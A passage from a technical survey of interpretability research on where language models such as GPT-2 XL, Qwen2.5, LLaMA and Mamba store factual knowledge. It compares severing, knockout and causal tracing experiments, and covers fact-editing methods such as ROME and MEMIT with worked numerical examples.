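The two drops in each row come from separate interventions, and freezing one kind of module also changes the input to the other. The drops are therefore not shares of a whole, even though they add up to about 100% in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA.

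Judged by the severing experiments alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B depends on MLPs at least as much as GPT-2 XL does, and less on attention. One would expect the opposite from a model that stores its facts in early attention.

### Two explanations for the Qwen results

Choe and colleagues conclude that the severing experiment is flawed. They argue that when one attention path is blocked, information can reach its destination through others, so severing does not suppress attention's contribution. An MLP works on each token separately, and freezing it interrupts the flow directly. They therefore used a knockout experiment, which removes a module's output entirely, and still held that early attention in Qwen stores much of the factual information.

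The other explanation, which is consistent with both results, is that early attention delivers information about the subject to the last subject token, and the MLPs above it must still process that information to produce the fact. Restoring early attention then has a large effect because it supplies clean input to working MLPs. Severing attention above the restored vector has little effect because the information has already arrived, while severing the MLPs removes the step that turns that information into an answer.

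*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* attributes the strong early attention in GPT-J to the identification of a name and the joining of its pieces, after which the MLPs use the result to add stored information about the subject. Guo and colleagues proposed a similar sequence for LLaDA, as did Liu and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B. Applying the GPT-J account to the severing results for Qwen is an inference, not a published finding.

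The explanations lead to different predictions for some experiments but not for others:

| Experiment at the last subject token | If attention supplies the fact and severing misses it | If attention supplies input for the MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a low-layer vector and freeze attention in all later layers | A clear drop, because fewer other paths remain | Little or no drop |
| Restore only the early attention output and freeze the later MLPs | Much of the effect remains | Most of the effect disappears |
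| Remove early attention from a clean run | Recall suffers | Recall suffers |

The experiment in the first row resembles the one on GPT-J, where freezing the attention modules at the last subject token did not change the curve. This counts against alternative attention paths in that model. Other tokens could still carry information, but they could also do so when the MLPs were frozen, and the effect still fell sharply. The explanation by Choe and colleagues would be stronger if they had frozen only one attention layer at a time in Qwen, because the other layers could then compensate. They describe replacing the target module's activation in selected layers, which is consistent with this.

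The second experiment would be the most informative for Qwen because it would test whether the clean attention output already contains the fact in a form that later tokens can use. Choe and colleagues started their severing experiment from a restored hidden state, which contains the results of all earlier modules, so their figures do not isolate what attention supplied.

The third row shows why a knockout experiment alone cannot determine whether early attention stores the fact or only identifies the subject for the MLPs to look up. Recall depends on early attention in both cases.

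Freezing the MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B removes 84% of the recovery, which for now favours the second explanation. If the attention output already contained the finished fact, most of the recovery should survive. Alternative paths might explain why severing attention has so little effect, but they do not explain the MLP result.

This argument is limited because a frozen MLP still adds the output it computed from the noisy subject, and that output may interfere with correct information already in the residual stream. Some of the 84% could be due to this interference, so the figure does not measure how much of the fact the MLPs supply. Early MLPs might also be needed to recognise the subject while storing nothing about it.

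### Why severing has so little to remove from attention

The design of the experiment gives a simpler reason to expect low figures for attention, one that does not depend on alternative paths. Choe and colleagues do not discuss this reason.

Suppose attention in layer 4 combines information from the tokens of "Space Needle" at the last token, "le". If the researcher restores the vector at "le" after layer 10, that vector already includes the clean result of layer 4, so freezing attention above layer 10 cannot remove it.

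If the researcher instead restores the vector at "le" after layer 2, attention in layer 4 still runs afterward. But the vectors at "Space" and "Need" are still noisy, so layer 4 has no clean information to gather from them, even when it isn't frozen. Freezing it at its corrupted output therefore changes little. In both cases, severing at one token fails to detect the step where attention combines the parts of the name.

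Unlike attention, an MLP at "le" reads only the vector at "le", which is clean, so freezing it replaces a clean output with a damaged one. The comparison between the two modules is therefore biased towards MLPs in any model whose attention mainly collects information from other parts of a damaged name.

Choe and colleagues are thus probably right that severing understates the role of attention. But the understated role is collecting information, so the bias is not evidence that attention stores facts. The bias also weakens one conclusion about GPT-J, whose unchanged curve shows only that the recovery does not need further attention at the last subject token. GPT-J may still need that attention to recognise the subject.

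Two changes to the experiment would reduce the bias. A researcher could restore all the subject tokens in a low layer and then freeze attention only at the last subject token, so that attention would have uncorrupted representations to draw on. Or they could sever attention in prompts with single-token subjects, where the subject has no other corrupted tokens. Choe and colleagues built a set of 100 such prompts but report only restoration results for it.

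### Mamba-2.8b

Sen Sharma and colleagues adapted severing to Mamba by restoring the running vector at one token while holding *s*, *g* or the block output *o* at its corrupted values there. They used the same 400 facts and subject swaps as in their restoration experiments.

| Token | Layers of the restored vector | What severing did |
|---|---|---|
| Last subject token | Up to about layer 27 or 28 | Blocking *o* reduced the effect most, then *g*, then *s*; all three reductions were large |
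| Last prompt token | Layers 47 to 50 | Blocking *o* or *s* reduced the effect strongly |

The result for *g* at the subject is the most striking, because restoring *g* alone had hardly any effect. The multiplication inside the Mamba block can explain the difference. Take the one-channel example from the description of that block, where *s* is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and *g* is 0.5 and 2. Suppose the restored running vector brings both states back to their clean values:

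| Frozen at its corrupted value | *s* | *g* | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| *s* | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *g* | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| *o*, and so both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Restoring *s* and *g* separately gained only 1 and 1.5, far less than the joint gain of 5.5. Freezing them separately loses 4 and 4.5, far more than 5.5 in total. The part of the product that needs both states counts towards neither in restoration and towards both in severing. A state that looks unimportant in one experiment can therefore look essential in the other without any contradiction. (The order of the losses depends on the numbers in the example.)

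Blocking *o* had to cause a large drop, because freezing *o* also blocks *s* and *g*. Sen Sharma and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the output projection W_o is important, but severing is no better than restoration at separating the effect of W_o from that of its input.

Mamba reads from left to right, so restoring the vector at "Jordan" leaves everything before it unchanged, and the memory that arrives from earlier tokens still belongs to the corrupted prompt. Any change in *s* at "Jordan" therefore comes from the restored vector there, which supplies new content and alters how the block reads the old memory. Freezing *s* blocks this response. It does not test whether Mamba needs clean information from other tokens to recover a fact at the subject, and later tokens can still receive what the block wrote to the memory at "Jordan".

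The same applies at the end of the prompt, where the effect of the running vector jumps after layer 46 and still depends on *s* for the next few layers. The memory from the subject is still Pelé's in this run, so *s* cannot be bringing in facts about Michael Jordan. The blocks just after the jump must be processing information already in the restored vector.

Drops in Mamba are not directly comparable in size with those in GPT, LLaMA or Qwen, because the transformer experiments froze modules at outputs computed from a noisy subject. In Mamba, the frozen states come from a real alternative subject and may push the model towards "soccer" over "basketball".

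### Comparison with Pythia-2.8b

Pythia-2.8b is a closer comparison because Sen Sharma and colleagues severed its attention and MLP outputs using the same kind of prompts. They conclude that modules have more distinct roles in recall at the early site in transformers than in Mamba.

Part of this difference follows from the architectures. If attention is frozen at a token in Pythia, the restored vector can still pass through the MLPs at that token. Mamba has no second route, so freezing either *s* or *g* disrupts the only path through the block. Mamba would therefore show less separation under severing even if it also looked up facts mainly by processing the subject token on its own.

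A finer experiment that froze only the term of *s* that comes from the current position, and not the term read from memory, could help to tell these possibilities apart. It would come closer to testing processing at the subject token, which is what distinguishes MLPs in a transformer. If freezing that term removed most of the recovery, Mamba's early site would resemble Pythia's more closely than the published severing results suggest.

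## Knockout experiments: blocking modules and connections between tokens

A knockout experiment removes part of the computation from an otherwise normal run and measures how much worse the model recalls facts. In GPT models, these experiments support the causal tracing result that early MLPs matter most at the last subject token and later attention carries information from the subject to the end of the prompt. This transfer also happens at a late stage in Llama 3, Mistral, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba. Unlike the GPT models, however, most Qwen2.5 models and one LLaMA model depend on early attention at the last subject token.

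Knockouts don't require a corrupted prompt. They test whether the model still produces the answer without a given state, whereas restoration tests whether a clean state is enough to bring the answer back.

### Removing a module or cutting a connection

Researchers knock out a module by setting its output at one token to zero. Later tokens can still attend to that token. Severing instead freezes the module's output at a corrupted value.

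Cutting a connection stops one token from directly using another. If researchers cut the connection from "le" to "downtown" in the Space Needle prompt, every module still runs, and "downtown" can still attend to "is" and "in", which can still attend to "le". MLPs have no connections to cut because they process each token separately.

In a transformer, the researcher cuts a connection by setting its attention score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The remaining weights then grow, because attention weights add to 1. If "downtown" gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens, removing the first raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

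Cutting the connection between two tokens in one layer may have little effect, since the same information can pass between them in another layer or travel through a third token. Researchers therefore usually cut the connection in several adjacent layers at once.

### Three steps of recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used both kinds of knockout on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They describe recall in three steps:

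1. Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at the last subject token.
2. Information about the relation, such as "is in downtown", reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the right answer from the subject's vector.

Evidence for the first step comes from knocking out modules. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the last subject token into a ranking of tokens, using the same calculation that turns the final vector into a prediction. They then measured the attributes rate, the share of the top 50 tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the Space Needle, "Seattle", "tower" and "Washington" might all count. The rate rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing ten adjacent early MLPs in GPT-2 XL reduced it by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention reduced it by less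 than 30%.

They tested the other two steps by cutting connections to the prompt's last token, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. In the middle to upper layers, cutting the connections from the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In earlier layers, cutting the connections from the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%. Within the subject, the last token mattered most. The prediction usually stayed the same when that was the only subject token the end of the prompt could attend to.

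Part of these drops is unrelated to facts, because GPT models rely heavily on the first position in the prompt, whatever word is there, and the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the connection to the first position intact, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, but the order of the two effects did not change.

For the third step, they also converted each attention output at the last token into a ranking of words. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's eventual answer ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31% for MLPs. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was only about 1,000 at that point, so attention did more than copy a top-ranked answer. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, at least one attention head's weights linked a subject token directly to the answer. This complicates the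 claim that MLPs store the facts, because late attention layers may store some too.

The conversion into words is approximate, especially in early layers. The attributes rate also measures how much the vector relates to the subject in general, so it could stay high even if the model lost the specific fact needed to complete the prompt.

### Module knockout in LLaMA, Qwen2.5 and the DeepSeek distillations

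Choe and colleagues used module knockout because severing attention in Qwen2.5 had little effect, even though restoring it had a large one. They zeroed either the attention or the MLP outputs at the last subject token across a sliding window of five layers, and collected the model's top 50 output tokens at each window position.

They scored these tokens with a modified attributes rate, which they call the objects rate:

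$$\text{objects rate} = \frac{\text{tokens similar to at least one candidate word}}{50} \times 100$$

The candidates again came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Geva and colleagues had required an exact match, but Choe and colleagues argued that this penalises models that express the same idea with a different word. They used Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and accepted any token with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to a candidate. This threshold accepts "laptop" for "computer" (0.71) and "painting" for "art" (0.72), but rejects "cinema" for "movie" (0.68).

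| Model | Early modules whose removal lowered the objects rate most clearly |
|---|---|
| Most GPT models | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.1-8B | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Attention |
| Most Qwen2.5 models | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen, 1.5B | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen, 7B | Inconsistent results |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen, 14B | Attention and MLP |
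| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of LLaMA, 8B | MLP |

The results broadly match those of the restoration experiments, but the exceptions weaken the idea that each family has its own mechanism. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token, but blocking early attention clearly lowered the objects rate. These findings are compatible because a module can be necessary without being sufficient.

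Choe and colleagues take the Qwen results as evidence that early attention stores many of the facts, although a knockout cannot show whether a module stores a fact or identifies the subject. They summarise the Qwen experiment as showing that attention contributes more than MLPs, but in the detailed results for Qwen2.5-1.5B they write only that removing early attention *also* caused a substantial drop.

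The knockout may also affect Qwen more than GPT-2 XL because the attention effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B is concentrated in the fourth layer, so a window of five layers can remove nearly all of it. If GPT-2 XL collects the pieces of a name over many layers, the layers outside the window can make up for the loss. The window also covers about 10% of the layers in GPT-2 XL, compared with 18% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 31% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. This explanation is an inference from the published results, and repeating the knockout on single-token subjects would help to test it.

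### Writing Mamba's recurrence as a matrix

Mamba has no attention weights to set to zero. But its recurrence is linear in its input *c*, the output of the short convolution, so one can calculate how much each earlier token contributes to the recurrence output *s*. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* gives the derivation.

For one channel with an empty memory at the start, the first two updates are

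$$z_1 = \Delta_1 B_1 c_1, \qquad z_2 = e^{\Delta_2 A}\,\Delta_1 B_1 c_1 + \Delta_2 B_2 c_2$$

Each new token adds a term and shrinks all the earlier ones. Continuing to token *i* and reading out the memory with *C* gives

$$s_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad M_{ij} = C_i^{\top} \exp\!\Big(A \sum_{k=j+1}^{i} \Delta_k\Big)\, \Delta_j B_j$$

*M*ᵢⱼ is the weight of token *j* in the output at token *i*. It combines what the block wrote to memory at token *j*, how much of that faded by token *i*, and how the block reads the memory there.

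The earlier example of the simplest recurrence, with *r* equal to 0.9 at "le" and 0.05 at the next three tokens, gives these weights for the output at "downtown":

| Source token | Weight |
|---|---|
| "le" | 0.9 × 0.95³ = 0.772 |
| "is" | 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.045 |
| "in" | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048 |
| "downtown" | 0.050 |

The remaining 0.086 belongs to the tokens before "le". To cut the connection from "le" to "downtown", a researcher replaces 0.772 with zero.

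Unlike a transformer, Mamba does not rescale its weights to add up to 1, so cutting the connection leaves the other weights the same and the output loses whatever "le" contributed. Mamba's weights can also be negative. Mamba-1 has one matrix of these weights for each channel, whereas a transformer has one for each attention head. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* estimates that Mamba has about three orders of magnitude more matrices than a transformer, counting a separate matrix for each number in a channel's memory.

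The match to attention is closer in Mamba-2, whose recurrence is equivalent to a form of linear attention. The standard code uses a faster method that gives the same output without calculating the attention matrix, so Endy and colleagues had to rewrite the layer before they could change individual entries.

### How the convolution leaks information past a cut connection

The matrix describes what happens to *c*, but the short convolution has already mixed each token with the three before it. In the Space Needle prompt, information from "le" is therefore also in *c* at "is", "in" and "downtown". If a researcher sets only the weight from "le" to "downtown" to zero, "downtown" can still receive information about "le" through these three positions within the same layer.

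Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to block information flow from one token to another by simply subtracting the first token's contribution from *s* at the second. Mamba-2.8b could often still use information from the blocked token, both when copying text and when recalling facts.

Removing the leaked information as well is hard because a SiLU function follows the convolution, so the amount to subtract for one token depends on what the other tokens contribute. Suppose "le" contributes 1 to the convolution at "is", before SiLU. If the other tokens together also contribute 1, removing "le" lowers the result from SiLU(2) = 1.76 to SiLU(1) = 0.73, a drop of 1.03. If they contribute −1, removing "le" lowers it from SiLU(0) = 0 to SiLU(−1) = −0.27, a drop of only 0.27.

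Wolf and colleagues offer a partial solution. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, so they treat that number as a weight and include it in a larger matrix:

$$H = G\,M\,Z\,K$$

*K* contains the convolution weights, *Z* the SiLU factors, *M* the recurrence weights from before, and *G* the gate values. The entry of *H* for "le" and "downtown" adds up all four routes, so setting it to zero would also remove the three that leak. Some of the influence of "le" would still remain, because the model used "le" to calculate the SiLU factors and the values of Δ, *B* and *C* at the next three tokens. Neither of the two knockout studies of factual recall in Mamba used the larger matrix *H*.

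### Blocking a token from all later tokens

Sen Sharma and colleagues instead intervened before the convolution. They replaced the blocked token's *a*, the result of the input projection, with the average of *a* over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This prevents the token from passing information about itself to later tokens within that layer, through either the convolution or the recurrence. They did this in Mamba-2.8b for 700 facts from six relations, using windows of ten layers, and measured the relative change in the answer's probability.

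| Blocked tokens | Layers where recall suffered most | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| All subject tokens | Early layers | Mamba assembles the name |
| All subject tokens | 43 to 48 | Mamba sends information about the subject to later tokens |
| Last subject token only | Around 20 and 21 | Mamba needs to have recognised the subject by this point |
| Other words in the prompt | Early to middle layers (drop of up to 50%) | Mamba passes on information about the relation |

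The late effect of the subject is the most convincing result, because restoration pointed to the same place, around layer 46 of 64.

Blocking only the last subject token had a weaker effect in the later layers than blocking the whole name. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that an earlier token can be more informative, as "Eiffel" is in "Eiffel Tower".

The effect around layers 20 and 21 is harder to interpret. Replacing *a* at a token also removes that token's own content from *s* at the same position, so only the gate still receives the token's real content in those layers. Recall may therefore suffer either because later tokens receive less information or because the block can no longer process the subject properly at its own position.

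The method also cannot block information flow to the last token of the prompt alone, because stopping a subject token from sending information also changes the representations of every token in between.

### Cutting single connections to the last token

Endy and colleagues cut only the connections that lead directly to the last token, as in the GPT experiments, by setting entries of *M* to zero in windows of nine layers. They compared three sizes each of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, as well as Falcon-Mamba, three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. The main comparison used 672 CounterFact prompts that all the compared models answered correctly. Using each model's own set of correct prompts gave similar results.

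Cutting the connections from the subject in the later-middle layers lowered the answer's probability in every model. In Mamba, the sensitive region was about 70% of the way through the network, which agrees with layers 43 to 48 in the other study. For Llama 3 and Mistral, the experiment supports the late part of the original GPT result, since these connections run through attention. It did not test MLPs or include Qwen.

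Other connections mattered in some architectures but not in others:

| Connection to the last token | Transformers | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| From the first token | Strong effect in nearly all models | No strong effect |
| From the relation words | Strong in the earliest layers of GPT-2, then weaker | Mainly in the later layers |
| From the last token itself | Little effect in Llama 3 and Mistral | Strong in later layers of Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, but not in Mamba-2 |

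The smallest models looked more like the larger ones when the windows were narrower. With nine-layer windows, which cover 37.5% of the layers in the smallest Mamba models, the smallest models had much larger drops than the others.

### Can researchers cut a single connection in Mamba?

Sen Sharma and colleagues thought it was too difficult to block the connection between tokens completely, because some information still leaks through. Endy and colleagues disagree, arguing that their simple method works since it reproduces the pattern known from transformers.

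These positions can be reconciled, because the drop in probability shows that the cut blocks something the model needs, but not that it blocks everything. A leaking cut can still have a large effect, especially if it covers the whole subject and nine layers. The leak probably makes the subject look less important than it is.

The convolution can also make the relation words look *more* important, a problem that neither study discusses. It puts information about the subject into *c* at the next three tokens, which in a short prompt may be most of the relation words. Cutting their connections to the last token then also removes some subject information. This could explain part of the late relation effect in Mamba, which appears at a stage when the model also sends subject information to the end of the prompt. A researcher could check this by using prompts with a longer gap between the subject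 and the end, and cutting only relation words that are at least four tokens after the subject.

### When do the relation words matter?

The two studies also reach different conclusions about the relation. In Mamba-2.8b, Sen Sharma and colleagues found a strong effect in the early to middle layers, which they saw as a similarity to GPT. Endy and colleagues found that Mamba depends on the relation words only in later layers, which they considered a difference from GPT-2.

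The interventions differ enough to explain this:

| | Sen Sharma and colleagues | Endy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Destination they blocked | The token itself and all later tokens | Only the last token |
| Point of intervention | Before the convolution | In the recurrence, after the convolution |
| Replacement | Average value | Zero |
| Facts | 700, from six relations | 672, from CounterFact |
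| Window | Ten layers | Nine layers |

Mamba may first combine the relation words with one another in the early layers and pass the result to the last token in much later layers. If so, blocking a relation word from all later tokens would do the most damage in the early layers, while cutting its direct connection to the last token would matter only in the late layers, and both findings would be correct. This explanation is not a published result, but a researcher could test it by applying both interventions to the same prompts.

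The study by Endy and colleagues compares better with the GPT work of Geva and colleagues, because both cut direct connections to the last token. It suggests that Mamba shares GPT's late transfer from the subject but not its early transfer from the relation words. This difference may be smaller than it looks, because some prompts put the relation before the subject. A relation word then occupies the first position, which GPT models rely on regardless of its content. When Geva and colleagues left that position connected in GPT-J, the effect of blocking the other words in layers 5 to 20 fell from about 20% to less than 5%.

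These cuts only affect how information moves between tokens, so they don't test whether some part of Mamba plays the role of early MLPs. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain the role of the gate or the convolution.

### An unexplained rise in the correct answer's probability

In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's connection to itself improved the prediction. When Endy and colleagues cut it in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. When they cut it in one layer at a time, only the last layer produced the rise. Cutting off the relation words in late layers also made the probability drop and then rise sharply. They call the result surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

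The rise may have little to do with facts. The model already ranked the right answer first on all 672 prompts, so any change that makes it more confident in its top prediction would raise that answer's probability. For example, if three possible answers have logits of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying the logits by five raises the first probability to 99% without adding any information.

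On this account, the last layer of Mamba-1 normally makes the prediction less certain, and the cut removes that effect. The account is speculative but would be easy to test. If it is right, the cut should raise the probability of the wrong answer on prompts that the model gets wrong. Until someone runs this test, a rise in the last few layers is poor evidence that a connection was hindering recall.

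### Channels with slow and fast decay

Endy and colleagues also tested which channels carry information from the subject to the last token, comparing the slowest-fading third of channels with the fastest-fading third. Cutting the subject's connections only in the slow channels lowered the answer's probability almost as much as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fast channels had little or no effect. The result held for Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba.

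Much of this follows from how they sorted the channels. The share of a token's content that survives in memory is

$$\bar{A}^{\,\Delta_{j+1} + \dots + \Delta_i}$$

where *Ā* is a fixed number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the memory. If the values of Δ add up to 2 between the subject and the end of the prompt, an entry with *Ā* = 0.9 keeps 81% of the content and an entry with *Ā* = 0.1 keeps 1%. Cutting a connection that carries only 1% can hardly change the answer.

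Because Δ depends on the prompt, Mamba could have preserved the subject in fast channels by keeping Δ small. With a sum of only 0.1, the fast entry would still keep 79%. The experiment suggests that Mamba does not usually rely on this. However, it provides little evidence about what those channels do at the subject itself, where they could still help to recognise the name or retrieve facts about it before the slow channels carry the result forward.

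## Editing experiments: where a fact can be changed

Researchers can change a single fact in a language model by rewriting a small part of its weights. In GPT models, LLaMA-3, Qwen2.5 and masked diffusion models, they can edit the early to middle MLPs at the last subject token, which is also where causal tracing finds the early site. In Mamba-2.8b, they can edit any of three matrices in a block.

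Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing results for an individual fact hardly predict which layer is best to edit. An edit can override a fact stored in other weights, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited weights stored the fact.

### How ROME changes one fact

ROME treats the last matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is the vector that enters the matrix and represents the subject. The value *v* = *Wk* is the vector that comes out and contains facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, Meng and colleagues would take three steps:

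1. **Find the key.** They run the model on the name "Space Needle" after 50 short pieces of random text, record the vector that enters *W* at "le" each time, and take the average. The random text makes the key less dependent on context.
2. **Find the new value.** They leave the weights alone and replace the MLP output at "le" with a trial vector, which they adjust by gradient descent until the model predicts "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
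3. **Change the matrix.** They add a small update to *W* so that the key now produces the new value.

With *k*\* for the key and *v*\* for the new value, the update is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The method is called rank-one editing because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row. *C* summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text and steers the update away from directions that many other keys share.

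In a toy example with a single output and *C* left out, suppose *W* is (2, 1), the key is (1, 2) and the new value is 9. The old value is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so the update has to add 5. The formula changes *W* to (3, 3).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Edited subject, (1, 2) | 4 | 9 |
| Similar subject, (1, 1) | 3 | 6 |
| Unrelated subject, (2, −1) | 3 | 3 |

The similar subject receives 3 of the 5 added points, or 60% of the update. Guo and colleagues call this share the trigger strength. Ideally it is high for every question about the edited fact and close to zero for other subjects.

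### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

Meng and colleagues evaluate an edit with three measures:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one in the original prompt.
- **Generalisation** is the same share for paraphrases of the prompt.
- **Specificity** is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other places in Seattle, in which the correct answer stays more probable than the new one.

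The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one poor result pulls it down sharply. These are the results for 7,500 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning inserted the new answer but also gave it to many neighbouring subjects. ROME lowered specificity by less than three points.

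Meng and colleagues then repeated the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this to confirm that MLPs at the early site store facts. When they edited attention in late layers, the model merely repeated the new answer.

The effects of a ROME edit differ from a simple swap of one fact for another. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After the edit, the model brings up Rome when the tower is mentioned more readily than it brought up Paris before. The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

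Studies define success differently. Liu and colleagues require the new answer to be the model's top prediction, and Park and Jo judge the text the model generates. Both tests are stricter than comparing two probabilities, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

### Edits in Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b

Mamba has no MLP, but ROME works with any matrix that maps one vector to another. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried it on the Mamba block's three projection matrices in every layer, using the first 2,000 CounterFact records.

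| Matrix | Key | What the edit changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_a, input projection | Running vector | Input to the convolution and recurrence | Works in early to middle layers, but generalises poorly in the earliest |
| W_g, gate projection | Running vector | Gate *g* | Works in many early to middle layers, fails suddenly at some middle ones, declines after about layer 43 |
| W_o, output projection | Product of *s* and *g* | Block output *o* | Best overall score and generalisation; declines after about layer 43 |

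Tracing alone would not have led Sen Sharma and colleagues to W_o. Its results could suggest W_g instead, because the gate's effect, though weak, was concentrated at the last subject token. They consider the success of editing W_o consistent with the strong effect of restoring *o*, but restoring *o* cannot separate the effect of W_o from that of its inputs.

The structure of the block could also explain the ranking, although nobody seems to have tested this. An edit to W_o can add any vector to the residual stream at the subject, while an edit to W_g can only rescale what *s* already contains, so it has almost no effect in channels where *s* is close to zero. This might also be why W_g fails at some layers.

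The decline after layer 43 probably occurs because Mamba-2.8b has by then begun sending information about the subject to later tokens. Knockouts suggest that this happens in layers 43 to 48. A change at "Jordan" after these layers comes too late to affect the answer, wherever the model stored the original fact.

For comparison, Sen Sharma and colleagues edited the last MLP matrix in Pythia-2.8b. They conclude that W_o in Mamba resembles this matrix, because edits to either one show good generalisation and specificity over a range of layers. This supports the match between W_o and the last matrix of an MLP. But edits to W_a and W_g can also succeed, so the result does not identify W_o as the place where Mamba stores facts.

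### MLP-only edits in LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5

Choe and colleagues proposed that early attention in Qwen2.5 stores much of the model's factual knowledge. Edits to the MLPs should work less well in Qwen than in LLaMA if they cannot override this knowledge.

The available results show no such difference. Park and Jo edited both models with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes many facts at once and spreads each update over several MLP layers. They tested 200 facts for each answer length from one to four tokens. The share of successful edits fell from 98% for one-token answers to 89% for four-token answers in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and from 100% to 95% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

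Liu and colleagues also found that MEMIT worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, with a success rate of 95.4% for 100 edits. The rate in Mistral-7B was 91.7%, even though attention played a much smaller role in Mistral in their tracing results.

The early attention effect in Qwen2.5 therefore does not prevent MLP edits from working. These edits do not rule out that attention also stores facts, because most of the MLPs that Liu and colleagues edited come after the early attention layers and could outweigh whatever attention had already supplied.

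### Editing attention and MLPs together

Liu and colleagues tested whether editing attention as well gives better results. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, treats the output matrix of an attention layer as another store. The key is the combined result of the attention heads before this matrix, and the value is the attention output. The method calculates an update for each kind of module and scales it by that module's share of the tracing effect:

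$$\hat{W}_{\text{MLP}} = W_{\text{MLP}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{MLP}}, \qquad \hat{W}_{\text{attn}} = W_{\text{attn}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{attn}}$$

With α set to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, the MLPs receive 70% of their calculated update and attention receives 30%. For Mistral-7B, the shares are 90% and 10%.

The baselines included ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and AlphaEdit, a version of MEMIT that restricts the update to directions that should leave other knowledge intact. These are the success rates on ZsRE, a set of factual questions:

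| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | Attention and MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 95.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| | 300 | 91.4% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| | 500 | 91.1% | 86.9% | 92.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 91.7% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
| | 300 | 84.3% | 73.2% | 87.8% |
| | 500 | 83.6% | 57.5% | 86.2% |

ROME did far worse. Its success rate in Qwen fell from 79% with 100 edits to 19% with 500. ROME is designed to change one fact at a time, so the decline is weak evidence about where the facts are.

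Joint editing beat MEMIT in every row, but by only 1.0 to 2.5 points in Qwen and 1.0 to 3.5 in Mistral. AlphaEdit, which edits only MLPs, did best in Qwen with 300 edits. On a second dataset, WikiData counterfact, joint editing beat MEMIT by 2.3 to 5.7 points in Mistral.

If the gain came from replacing facts stored in attention, it should be clearly larger in Qwen, where attention's share in tracing was three times as large. The gain is not clearly larger in percentage points, but Qwen had less room to improve, and with 100 or 300 ZsRE edits, joint editing removed a larger share of Qwen's remaining failures. The results therefore don't clearly show whether the gain came from replacing facts stored in attention.

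The comparison with MEMIT also changes two things at once, because joint editing adds an attention update and shrinks the MLP update. A smaller MLP update may reduce interference between hundreds of edits, which could explain why joint editing preserved slightly more unrelated answers. After 500 ZsRE edits in Qwen, 34.4% of unrelated answers stayed the same, compared with 32.5% under MEMIT. Liu and colleagues varied α and found that moderate values worked best, but changing α also alters both updates. A better control would shrink the MLP update by the same amount and leave attention unedited.

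### Edits in masked diffusion models

Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to LLaDA and Dream by adding one mask token for each token of the new answer. They calculated the key and the new value from this fully masked input.

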